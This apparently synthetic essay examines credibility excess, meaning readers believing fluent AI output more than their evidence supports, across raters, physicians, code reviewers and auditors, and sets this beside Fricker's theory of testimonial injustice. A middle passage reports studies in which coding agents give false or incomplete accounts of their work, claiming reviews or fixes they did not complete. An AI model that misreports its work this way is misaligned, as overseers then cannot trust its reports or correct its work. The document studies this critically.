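# Credibility excess toward fluent AI systems in human oversight

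## What human overseers of AI have to judge

Human overseers of AI rate, review, approve or audit what AI systems produce, before or after anyone acts on it. They can seldom confirm everything they read, so they must also decide how far to believe it. Credibility is the degree of belief a hearer gives to a claim because of who or what made it and how. Giving a claim more credibility than the hearer's evidence supports is an error called credibility excess, and giving it less is called credibility deficit. Both terms come from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who applied them to human speakers. Language models give the problem a new form because they produce fluent text (grammatical, well-organised, confident and easy to read) whether or not the content is true.

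### Four overseers

A rater who helps train a model sees a request and two answers, and marks which answer she prefers, usually on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie, and then kept only the winner for training. The rater has no answer key. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong.

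Her choices feed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect raters' choices and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives any text a single score that estimates how well raters would like it. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, so an answer's truth affects its score only as far as the raters noticed it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them in the raters' place, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. RLHF was the centre of attention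 in early 2023, but it is now one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics. AI models also now supply some of the ratings. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Expertise helps the rater less than one might hope. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, with the documents built to three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they chose the one built to be better in 67% of judgements. When they scored documents against a list of criteria, the better one scored higher 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Taken together, the direct comparisons recovered the intended order well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.908. This helps with training, which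 pools many choices, but does little for a lawyer judging a single document.

Another kind of overseer is the professional who receives advice from an AI system. She usually sees one answer and can compare it with her own opinion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians in this position. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers and cited sources of a system built on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

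When a physician had been right and the system wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 cases if she thought none of the cited sources supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one did, even though the sources were in her own speciality. These counts are small, and the two groups depend on the physicians' own judgements of the sources, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind.

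A developer who hands programming to an AI agent has to approve both the code and the actions the agent asks permission to take while writing it, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Even among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

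Developers often start out wary of AI-written code, though. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from people and from AI systems. Nearly 65% reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones, and the share who would block approval while doubt remained was 43.9% for these, compared with 19.4% for human-written ones. These are survey answers, and developers may act differently in practice. The paper also describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues labelled code revisions as human or AI work for 385 developers. The label had no statistically supported effect on what the developers accepted, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

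Agent-written code is often reviewed only by other agents, at least on the record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that among agent-written pull requests with recorded reviews in popular repositories, other agents did all the reviewing in 59% and humans did all of it in 10%. The human share could be larger, because maintainers may also read a change without leaving a comment.

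Finally, an auditor reads a system's account of its own work. People tend to look at such accounts instead of the work itself, as when a developer delegates a task, goes away, and comes back to a summary. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 of these reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. The new code discarded any block of instructions that began with a comment, and every block did, so it never created the tables.

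Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured the same fault under controlled conditions in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models collections of files small enough to take in and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the log. Even by that lenient standard, agents left files untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The mix varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 48 of 100 runs, while Grok-4.6 did so in 8 but failed to mention the gap in 54. Agents that made the false claim also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. An auditor could catch all this by reading the log, but summaries are usually meant to spare the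 auditor that work.

### Judging without checking

In each of these jobs, overseers stop checking at some point, most often because they run out of time, but also because they lack expertise. Sometimes no check exists. Yang, Chen and colleagues note that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad and a weak one can win because the law is favorable, so even the outcome of the case is a poor measure of the brief's quality.

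People had to judge claims they could not test long before AI. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) make the familiar point in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that because nobody can master every subject, everyone depends on the testimony of others, including scientists and journalists. Someone who cannot test a claim judges it by its source and presentation. In research on the early web, Fogg's *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* similarly proposed that users judge a website's credibility by the elements they notice and the meaning they give to each. On this account, an attractive layout can raise a site's credibility, and a serious flaw does not lower it if no one notices.

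Several of the usual cues about a source are missing or weak for AI output. A reviewer who knows a colleague's track record, and that he has worked on this part of the program for years, has evidence about his next change. Developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues gave such cues less weight for AI-written code and looked instead at the skill of the person who prompted the system and the size of the change.

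A model has a track record too, but it is a poor guide to how the model will do on other kinds of task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, call the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because these systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at other, simpler ones. A human lawyer who has argued a hard appeal well can presumably be relied on to count the days to a deadline, but the same inference is unsafe for a model.

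That leaves presentation. In a person's work, presentation carries some information, because clear structure takes effort and people who take trouble over form have often taken trouble over substance. A language model can produce clear structure with almost no effort, and developers also train for it. According to Lambert, RLHF largely shapes style, including tone, warmth and layout, and raters' known bias toward long or flattering answers can carry over into the finished model. An overseer who relies on presentation is therefore relying on a cue that earlier raters' preferences helped to produce.

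### The reviewer and the point of law

Suppose a supervising lawyer has to file a motion by five o'clock, and at twenty to five a colleague hands her an AI-written research note on whether a time limit runs from the date of an injury or from the date the client discovered it. The note begins with its conclusion, that the limit runs from discovery. Three numbered paragraphs follow, each relying on a case, and a short final paragraph rebuts the obvious counter-argument. The lawyer does not practise in this field. In twenty minutes she can confirm that the three cases exist, but she cannot read them properly, find out whether later courts narrowed them, or work out whether they bind the court hearing her motion.

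Confirming that cited cases exist is easier than judging whether they support the point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) separates fabricated authorities from real ones that do not support the point, because the two need different checks. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues more generally that a legal claim is not reliable just because it sounds plausible or cites a real source. The authority has to support that proposition, in that jurisdiction, on that date and at that stage of the proceedings. Checking software would help only partly. The best system in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reached 68.8% on F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, and it was weakest where a real source's content had been misdescribed.

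Her risk of a wrong note is not trivial. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial legal research tools from 2024 gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Newer models have not been steadily more reliable. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated citations more often than the best mid-2024 release of GPT-4o. In a case that a federal court considered in October 2026, the person responsible for the filings conceded taking some of the legal points in them from Westlaw's AI tool without checking them.

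People tend to use the word "trust" for four separate things in the lawyer's situation. The first is the credibility of the claim. After reading the note, she might put the chance that time runs from discovery at 95%.

Trust in the proper sense is an attitude toward the source, and it carries over from one question to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers think it involves relying on someone plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. A standard example of reliance without trust is an alarm clock, whose owner is disappointed but not betrayed when it breaks. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) questions whether "trusting" an AI system can mean anything more than relying on technology that will probably work. Trust and credibility differ either way, because the lawyer may be wary of AI tools in general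 and still find this particular note convincing.

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, as when a lawyer files a motion based on it. She might file despite serious doubts because the court closes at five, or believe the output and hold back because a mistake would ruin the client. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on AI advice and concluded that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted their teachers more than AI but turned to the AI more, because it was always available and they were not embarrassed to ask it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system and neglect information that contradicts it, appears in people's reliance on the system.

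A tool's reliability is its rate of correct answers on questions like this one, in conditions like these. It does not depend on the lawyer's state of mind. *Update Opacity* (2026) ties reliability to whether a system continues to perform as intended in its context of use. The word "continues" matters because a vendor can change the model overnight while the notes look the same.

If the tool is right on 80% of such questions, she knows this, and nothing she can assess in the note improves those odds, then her evidence supports about 80% confidence in its answer. If she is 95% confident, the difference is credibility excess, even if the note turns out to be correct, because the standard is her evidence and not the result. Real cases are less clear, because she probably has no figure for the tool's reliability, and the note's orderly argument may be some evidence that its answer is right.

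The central question is when an overseer's belief in fluent output exceeds her evidence, and what happens when it does. The lawyer's misplaced belief may lead to one bad filing. A rater's influences a reward model, which is then applied to answers no human will ever see. A developer's affects code that other people build on, and an auditor's leaves unfinished work recorded as finished, so the next agent may start from it. Refusing to believe the system can also cause errors. If the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had ignored it, they would have kept 23 right answers that they lost, but also left 110 wrong ones uncorrected.

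## Credibility deficit and excess in the work of Fricker and her critics

Fricker (2007) wanted to explain a wrong that prejudiced hearers do to speakers. *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. When she tells the fiancé's father, he answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He may mean it kindly, since he can see her distress, but he has refused to believe the one person who could have told him how his son died.

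### The hearer's duty

Fricker thinks that hearers need stereotypes because they often have only a moment to judge a speaker. Some stereotypes are reliable, such as the assumption that doctors know more about rashes than bus drivers do. But a prejudice is a generalisation that people hold despite the evidence against it, and an identity prejudice concerns someone's social identity, such as race, gender or class. It can influence even hearers who would sincerely reject the stereotype, because it works through images shared across a society.

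Fricker thinks hearers have an obvious duty to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence "that he is offering the truth". She doubts that anyone could make this an exact science. Prejudice rarely makes people believe nonsense or reject the undeniable, but it slightly raises or lowers their confidence in a claim, which matters when the change is enough to move them between doubt and acceptance.

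Fricker first describes an excess somewhat differently, as more credibility than the speaker would have received without the prejudice. The two standards can give different results. A juror might believe most witnesses too little but, out of snobbery, believe a well-spoken one exactly as far as the evidence warrants. That witness receives an excess by Fricker's first description, but not by the standard of the evidence. Only comparison with the evidence measures accuracy, and Fricker's critics mostly use that standard.

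Fricker defines testimonial injustice in general as a credibility deficit caused by the hearer's prejudice. In the survey chapter *Epistemic Injustice*, McGlynn points out that the prejudice can be of any kind, which later writers have mostly missed. For example, journal referees who dogmatically dislike a research method can commit a testimonial injustice against an author who uses it. Fricker is mainly concerned, though, with deficits caused by identity prejudice, and above all by prejudices that follow a person through work, law, politics and the rest of life.

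Her chief example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a young white woman, Mayella Ewell. The jurors convict him even though whoever beat Ewell led with the left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled. On Fricker's reading, their prejudice is so deep that they sincerely believe he is guilty, rather than privately thinking him innocent and convicting him out of spite. Their judgment is therefore both inaccurate and unjust.

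The two failures also don't always occur together. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a stranger on the web, takes him for a medical doctor, and therefore discounts his opinion on a question of moral theory. He is in fact an ethicist too, so she has given him a credibility deficit, but Fricker thinks she has done him no injustice, and would say the same if the mistake came from a very careless search. Carelessness is a fault in the hearer's thinking, while injustice requires something ethically bad in her judgement, which for Fricker is prejudice. A speaker can also suffer this injustice when what she says is false. McGlynn describes someone with misleading evidence whose audience dismisses her out of racism. Her claim is false, but her hearers had no independent reason to doubt it, and they have still treated her unjustly.

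### Why Fricker excused excess

In a 1998 article, Fricker wrote as if credibility deficit and credibility excess were both injustices, but by 2007 she had changed her mind.

Part of her reason is that an excess does not insult anyone as a knower. She describes an overworked family doctor whose patients ask questions that only a specialist could answer properly. They believe him too much, which burdens him with the worry that his best advice may mislead them. She also describes a professor who asks a junior colleague to criticise a paper before a conference, but the colleague admires her too much to find the faults. Both are worse off for the excess, but they enjoy more esteem as knowers than they have earned, so Fricker concludes that nobody has wronged them in that capacity.

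Fricker's other reason is that credibility is not generally finite, so people do not have to share it out. Wealth and health care raise questions of fair shares because there may not be enough to go round, but a hearer can believe one honest witness and still believe the next. The evidence already determines how much credibility each should get.

Fricker allows one exception, the case of a boy who grows up in a ruling elite and whose school, accent and confident manner lead almost everyone to believe him too readily. Over the years he becomes dogmatic and impervious to criticism, until he can no longer develop some of the virtues of a good thinker. Fricker thinks he has probably suffered a testimonial injustice, but only a cumulative one, since no single instance of excess wronged him enough to count.

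In all these cases Fricker asks whether the excess wrongs the person who receives it. A more ordinary problem is that the doctor's patients may act on bad advice. That loss of accuracy would be just as large if no one had wronged anyone.

### Whether one speaker's excess is another's deficit

José Medina's *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* (2011) examines how credibility excess affects people other than those who receive it. Medina agrees with Fricker that credibility is not scarce in the way food or water can be. But he thinks hearers always judge it by comparison, so trusting some people more than they merit ranks others lower. He also thinks examining one exchange at a time is short-sighted, because these comparisons build up over years and across a society.

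Yap (2017), in *Credibility Excess and the Social Imaginary in Cases of Sexual Assault*, explains that Fricker concentrates on Tom Robinson's credibility deficit at his trial, while Medina finds a ranking in the courtroom, with white men above white women and white women above black men. Mayella Ewell's word outweighs Robinson's, but the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can both speak about her more credibly than she can speak for herself. Yap applies the idea to real cases of sexual assault. Because people picture rapists as monsters, an accused man who seems ordinary can receive excess credibility, which harms his accuser.

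According to Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, Medina's argument treats two separate claims as one. The first is that an excess is unfair because it makes what people get disproportionate to what they merit. This can be true even when nobody has a deficit, as when a teacher marks most essays correctly but her favourites' too high. The second is that believing one person too much can mean believing another too little. Picinali shows that this has to happen only when the competing claims cannot both be true and one of them must be.

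In Picinali's example, a historian wants to know how a war began. One survivor blames state X and another blames state Y. The evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for X and 0.2 for Y, which leaves 0.3 for other explanations, such as a third state or an accident. If the historian overrates the first survivor and puts X at 0.6, she can keep Y at 0.2 and take the extra 0.1 from the other explanations. Neither survivor suffers a credibility deficit, because neither proposed those explanations.

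In a criminal trial, the defendant is either guilty or not, so the probabilities of guilt and innocence add up to one, and whatever the jury wrongly adds to one side it takes from the other. Fricker seems to concede this when she calls Robinson's trial a "zero-sum contest". Her claim that credibility is *generally* not finite allows for exceptions, but criminal trials are a large exception.

Fricker could fairly reply that this kind of scarcity creates no puzzle about fair shares. The probabilities that the evidence supports also add up to one, so a juror who follows the evidence can always give both sides their due. That answers the philosopher David Coady, who thinks credibility is clearly finite because nobody could rationally believe everyone completely. The evidence never supports believing everyone completely, so giving people their due doesn't require it.

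When credibility is scarce, however, giving one person too much leaves another with too little, and Medina has found a gap in Fricker's account here. If a jury has nothing against the defendant but believes a police officer too readily because the officer is white, the defendant suffers a credibility deficit caused by a prejudice in the officer's favour. Fricker says that she will deal only with prejudices against people, so her definition of the central case does not clearly cover this defendant. The legal scholar Jasmine Gonzales Rose, whose work Picinali is answering, calls what happens to the defendant a "transferred epistemic harm".

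### Excess for oneself, one's peers and experts

Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues that a hearer can do everything Fricker asks and still treat a speaker unjustly. For example, the men on a research team might judge each female colleague to be exactly as reliable as the evidence indicates, but think, without grounds, that they themselves are even more reliable. When a woman reports something they do not already believe, they reject it. Lackey calls this hearer-excess, because the hearers give themselves undeserved credibility.

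This does not obviously defeat Fricker. If credibility means belief in what someone says, the woman has suffered a plain deficit, because the evidence supports her report and the men do not believe it. Lackey considers a stricter duty that would cover this case by also requiring hearers to believe whatever their estimate of the speaker warrants. She objects that the men could satisfy it, accept every report, and still overrate themselves, leaving the women without the standing in the team that they deserve. To separate standing from accuracy, she supposes that the men underrate the women slightly and themselves more. Their opinion of the women is now less accurate, but she thinks it is less insulting to the women.

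In peer-excess, a hearer overrates the other members of a speaker's group. A man might judge a female colleague correctly but think too highly of every other man in the department. Lackey compares this to a government that owes every citizen a $10,000 tax break but gives black citizens $10,000 and white citizens $20,000. Black citizens have received what they were owed but still have a complaint. In the department, the woman is at a disadvantage when she disagrees with a male colleague, because the hearer will side with him. The thesis *Adjust Both* concludes that repairing deficits alone is not enough, because the hearer will keep favouring the wrong person if one speaker's excess remains larger than another's corrected deficit.

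Some evidence suggests that favouritism of this sort is common. Lackey cites an experiment in which Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner asked white participants to assess two college applicants, one white and one black. One had better school grades and the other had better test scores. Participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice gave more weight to whichever result favoured the white applicant. They could do this without thinking badly of the black applicant.

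Expert-excess is the credibility people give experts, beyond what the evidence supports, because they are experts. Lackey's example is the prosecution of carers for shaking babies to death. Doctors typically testified that three signs (bleeding beneath the membranes around the brain, bleeding in the retina, and brain swelling) could only be caused by violent shaking. They added that the baby must have lost consciousness at once, which implicated the last person to be with the child while it was alert. In 1996, this testimony was enough to convict a woman who had always said she was innocent, although no one had witnessed any shaking and there was no other apparent sign of injury, and she was sentenced to eighteen years. From 2001, researchers reported that infections and illnesses such as sickle-cell anaemia could produce the same signs, and that a baby could stay conscious for hours or days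 after an injury. Lackey regards the original science as debunked, though doctors still disagree about how much the three signs can prove.

Lackey understates how hard it is to settle whether the jurors of 1996 believed the doctors too much. To someone with no medical training, agreement among doctors that only one cause is possible is strong evidence, and a good character reference does little to outweigh it. But strong evidence should still leave some room for doubt, and Lackey's better point is that nothing the defence could realistically produce would have made a difference. She also concedes that Fricker might not call this testimonial injustice, since "expert" is not a social identity in Fricker's sense. Whatever the injustice is called, the jury still made an error of accuracy, and that error harms the defendant rather than the doctors whom the jury overrated.

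Lackey also offers a counterexample to Fricker's claim that excess does not insult. In her example, people at a party treat a black man as the authority on illegal drugs simply because he is black. They credit him with more knowledge than they have reason to, and he is immediately and rightly offended. Even if the insult lies in the stereotype and the excess is only a symptom, the stereotype is about what he knows, so it is hard to see how it could fail to affect him as a knower. Fricker's claim therefore seems too general, even if it holds for the doctor and the professor.

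Comparing one speaker with another matters because speakers are people. Lackey thinks that for coffee cups and computers, it is enough to match belief to the evidence. Whether today's AI systems belong in the same category is a further question.

### Evidence one should have had

A hearer can also make her evidence fit her opinions by avoiding evidence that conflicts with them. Lackey gives the example of a daughter who is responsible for making sure the cat is indoors at night. Busy texting her friends, she forgets to check, believes the cat is in the house, and leaves it out in the cold. Nothing she has in mind counts against her belief, but the belief is unjustified because she should have looked. White supremacists who read only what other white supremacists write are in a similar position, since their views may fit everything they have seen.

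A defender of Fricker might say that such people do have the relevant evidence, since they know they have not looked. Lackey replies that the daughter was too distracted to remember she had not checked, and that the white supremacist may have no idea what he is missing. Both may know that contrary evidence exists somewhere, but everyone knows that about almost everything they believe.

Lackey therefore proposes a wider duty. A hearer should match her judgements of all the relevant members of a conversation or community, herself included, to the evidence she has and the evidence she should have, and then believe accordingly. As a rule for accuracy, this is a smaller change than it seems, because a person who followed the evidence about everyone, and not only about the speaker, would already avoid the scientists' mistake. Including evidence she should have had changes more, because it makes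 some beliefs unjustified even though they fit everything she knows. Lackey speaks of injustice here only when prejudice explains the failure to look for evidence, as when a man underrates his female colleagues because he has never bothered to read their work.

She gives no general rule for how much looking is enough, and the answer must depend on what a person is able and obliged to do. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to read neurology journals, but a prosecutor preparing another shaken-baby case after 2001 could have read them, and arguably should have.

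### A model of excess inside a group

Fricker has since accepted a separate category of distributive epistemic injustice, the unfair distribution of goods such as education and information. Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, applies a similar idea to high confidence in true claims, which is often scarce even if credibility never is. Dyck uses a computer simulation to study who gets this confidence when members of a dominant group believe one another too much.

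The simulation builds on a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which a community of doctors has two treatments. The doctors know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new, and they know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is a fixed number such as 0.1. B is in fact better. Such problems are called two-armed bandits, after slot machines, because the player chooses between two arms with different odds.

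Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence, C, that B is better. In every round she gives the treatment she currently prefers to n patients and reports the results to everyone. Only reports about B teach anyone anything, since A's success rate is already known. If a report lists s successes in n uses of B, a doctor who takes it at face value revises her confidence by Bayes' rule:

C_new = C / (C + (1 − C) × ((0.5 − ε) / (0.5 + ε))^(2s − n))

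The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures, so her confidence rises when successes outnumber failures and falls when they don't keep up. If everyone's confidence falls below one half, they all switch to A, produce no more evidence about B, and stay wrong permanently. Dyck counts the community as having reached the truth when every member is more than 99% confident in B.

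Dyck then adds mistakes in reporting. Each doctor records an outcome correctly with probability r, her reliability, and otherwise records the opposite. A hearer assumes a reliability of c, the credibility she gives the reporter, and so replaces ε in the formula with (2c − 1)ε. She gives the report its proper weight if c equals r and too much if c is greater than r. Dyck sets r at 0.85 for every doctor. Members of the dominant group assign one another a credibility between 0.85 and 1, while all other judgements of credibility are correct.

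Suppose ε is 0.1 and two undecided doctors read a report of seven successes in ten. The doctor who assumes the correct reliability of 0.85 becomes about 76% confident in B, and the one who assumes perfect reliability becomes about 84% confident. If the report instead gives three successes in ten, their confidence falls to about 24% and 16%. Excess credibility makes the second doctor overreact to both good and bad results.

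Dyck ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 12, 24 or 48 doctors and a marginalised group of between one twelfth and one half of the total. As the dominant group's excess grew, the community reached the truth less often, because an unlucky run of results more easily drove its members away from B. When the community did reach the truth, it took fewer rounds on average. Members of the dominant group became 99% confident sooner than the others, and their average confidence along the way was slightly higher. Dyck found no clear trend in the marginalised group's speed, so its disadvantage is that it falls behind the dominant group.

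Dyck argues that it would be irrational for the marginalised doctors to try to catch up by copying the dominant group's reactions, because they would have to revise their opinions in a way that conflicts with what they believe about the reporters. A bookmaker could then offer them a series of bets, each acceptable at the time, that together guaranteed a loss. Dyck thinks that forcing the doctors to revise their opinions this way would be another injustice.

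It is less clear that the dominant group's lead is worth having. Dyck measures it only in simulations where the doctors end up believing the truth, and when early results are unlucky, the dominant group is quicker to give up the better treatment. Even when its doctors are right, they are more confident than they should be. In the example above, a doctor who began undecided and has just reached 99% confidence on her own group's reports has evidence that supports only about 96%. Her group does better if the aim is confidence in a true claim, but the marginalised doctors' beliefs fit the evidence more closely. The lead may still bring grants and reputation in a profession that rewards whoever commits first, but Dyck's model does not include these.

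The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. The formulas don't represent prejudice, so the same loss would follow if the dominant group overrated its members through an honest mistake. Doctors who gave every report its proper weight also lose accuracy, because they depend on their colleagues to keep testing B.

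## Whether an AI system can receive too much credibility

Miranda Fricker and her critics wrote about people who believe other people. An argument that extends credibility excess to AI systems has three premises:

1. Overseers believe some claims partly because a model asserts them.
2. Their evidence supports some degree of belief in those claims.
3. Features of the output that do not track accuracy push their belief above that degree.

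Overseers therefore sometimes give models a credibility excess. This conclusion does not apply to an overseer who has run the code and watched it work, because she no longer depends on the model's claims. Nor does it mean that overseers generally believe models too much. If a developer starts out distrusting AI-written code, a tidy explanation might raise her trust to the right level.

Injustice is not part of the argument. Showing that the excess also wrongs someone requires identifying that person and explaining what is unjust about how the overseer treats them.

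### Instruments and testifiers

People believe thermometers too, without thinking that a thermometer asserts anything. If an AI model doesn't make assertions either, premise 1 is false as stated.

The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker) takes roughly this view in *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023). Her basic case of testimony is one person telling another something face to face. Letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages differ from that case, but a human being is still the original source. She calls the output of Siri, satnavs and ChatGPT "fake testimony" because it imitates an intentional act of communication that never took place. She treats it as a separate question how far this changes what people can learn from such output.

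Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion on ethical grounds. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat assertion as an action that only a moral agent can perform, because whoever asserts something must be able to answer for it. If machines cannot bear responsibility for what they do, they cannot answer for the truth of their output either. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks instead at how models work, and concludes that their output can resemble human judgment even though the models do not form beliefs, weigh evidence or have anything at stake.

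Others find the thermometer a poor comparison. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, see good reasons for and against saying that chatbots assert things, and settle on a middle category, "proto-assertors". Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, starts from Miranda Fricker's distinction, taken from Edward Craig, between informants, who take part in an exchange, and mere sources of information. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated by evasive answers, which is how they treat informants. Petruzella grants that some researchers and developers consistently treat the output as data. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, do class beliefs formed from chatbots with beliefs formed from instruments, but add that a user can't ask a thermometer a follow-up question. They think users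 can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", more than an object but less than an animal or a person.

The argument about excess does not depend on settling this dispute. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which today's systems probably lack. Bell proposes that philosophers model these systems as testifiers anyway, while keeping track of the differences. Marchal and colleagues list Elizabeth Fricker's more recent work among the sceptical views. They think that the effects of AI systems on people matter more for ethics and safety than whether the systems have justified beliefs. In the same spirit, Premise 1 can be changed slightly to say that overseers believe some claims partly because a model produced text that reads as an assertion.

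Elizabeth Fricker's view may even help the argument. A colleague who says without hedging that a time limit runs from the date of discovery puts her reputation at risk, which is some evidence that she has checked. A model has nothing at stake when it produces the same sentence. An overseer who reads that sentence as she would read her colleague's credits it with a commitment that nobody made. She may still have good reason to believe it if the model has done well on similar questions, just as a record of accurate readings is a reason to trust a thermometer.

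In *Credible LLMs*, a talk on work in progress, Löschke (2025) argues that people now use models as advisers and should therefore judge them by standards for advisers. Reliability alone is too weak a standard. A climber who must get off a mountain before dark may rely on an old rope she doubts, but the rope doesn't give her reasons to act, as advice does. On the usual account, trustworthiness requires goodwill as well as reliability, and AI systems lack goodwill. One response is to require AI systems to match ethical values instead, but Löschke thinks some of those values have little to do with, say, a system that gives financial advice.

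Löschke therefore proposes credibility, which requires an adviser to know the field and be truthful. Löschke offers it as a replacement for trustworthiness in the abstract but asks for both in the slides. Since a model has no motives, Löschke's slides restate truthfulness as three rules for its output: the model should not nudge people toward a course of action, tell them what they want to hear or pretend to have expertise it lacks.

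Credibility in this sense is a quality of the adviser, whereas in the three premises it is a hearer's belief. A model that flatters and bluffs has little of this quality, but hearers may still believe a great deal of what it says. Löschke's proposal therefore supports the argument by describing the quality an overseer should look for. It is less useful for detecting that quality, because a bluff works only when the hearer cannot recognize it.

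### How much belief the evidence supports

Premise 2 assumes that an overseer's evidence supports some degree of belief, but with a chatbot that degree may be hard to determine. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty. Heersmink and colleagues think users struggle to match their trust to a model's merits, partly because they cannot inspect its data or algorithm, and partly because a smooth conversation gives them little reason to wonder about either.

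But the argument does not depend on an exact figure. Someone who knows only that a tool is right on between 60% and 90% of such questions, and has no other evidence, is still too confident at 97%. Having no evidence about the tool at all is a reason to be less confident.

She might also reason that the model learned from people who checked their facts. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) accepts that models inherit "artifacts of testimonial practice", but argues that this history supports belief only if corrections that depended on the facts survive training. The paper predicts that general patterns of a practice will survive more consistently than source identities, reasons for doubt or exact wording. If so, a model trained on legal opinions would reproduce the style of a careful opinion more reliably than the details that made it careful.

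Premise 3 depends on such a gap between how a model sounds and how accurate it is. If a model hedges mostly when it is wrong and sounds firm mostly when it is right, its tone gives an overseer evidence of its accuracy. The premise can therefore hold for one model but not another, or for law but not arithmetic, and only experiments can show how often fluent wording misleads.

### The stereotype of the objective machine

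Miranda Fricker mainly discusses stereotypes about social identity. A model has no social identity, but many people think of machines as neutral and exact. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) suggests that this apparent objectivity can add credibility to AI-generated accounts even when they repeat social prejudices.

The stereotype that machines are accurate can influence readers in some of the same ways as the prejudices Fricker describes. A reader may apply it before she has read a word, and it may sway her even if she would readily agree that chatbots make things up. But it arose differently, as a reasonable generalisation from machines such as calculators, which are accurate. Extending it to language models, which generate text by choosing likely continuations, is a mistake, but it counts as prejudice only when people hold on to it despite the evidence.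 Some people hold the opposite stereotype, as the wariness of AI-written code in the survey by Rahman and colleagues suggests.

The comparison also fails when it comes to power. The jurors' prejudice in *To Kill a Mockingbird* helped keep white people above black people. A belief that software is objective doesn't raise the software's standing, although it may benefit the company that sells it or the manager who wants to replace staff with it.

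The three premises do not require a stereotype. Clear prose could raise a reader's belief even if she did not know that a machine wrote it. Fricker's idea of comparing belief with evidence therefore applies to models, but her explanation of why people misjudge speakers applies only in part.

### The nurse and the summary

A case makes it easier to discuss whether anyone is wronged. A hospital doctor has to decide whether a patient needs a dose of an anti-seizure drug. A missed dose could bring on a seizure, and a double dose could make the patient seriously ill. A nurse tells the doctor she saw a colleague give the dose that morning. An AI summary of the patient's record, neatly laid out and free of hedging, lists no dose. The nurse is right, because her colleague gave the dose but went off shift without recording it.

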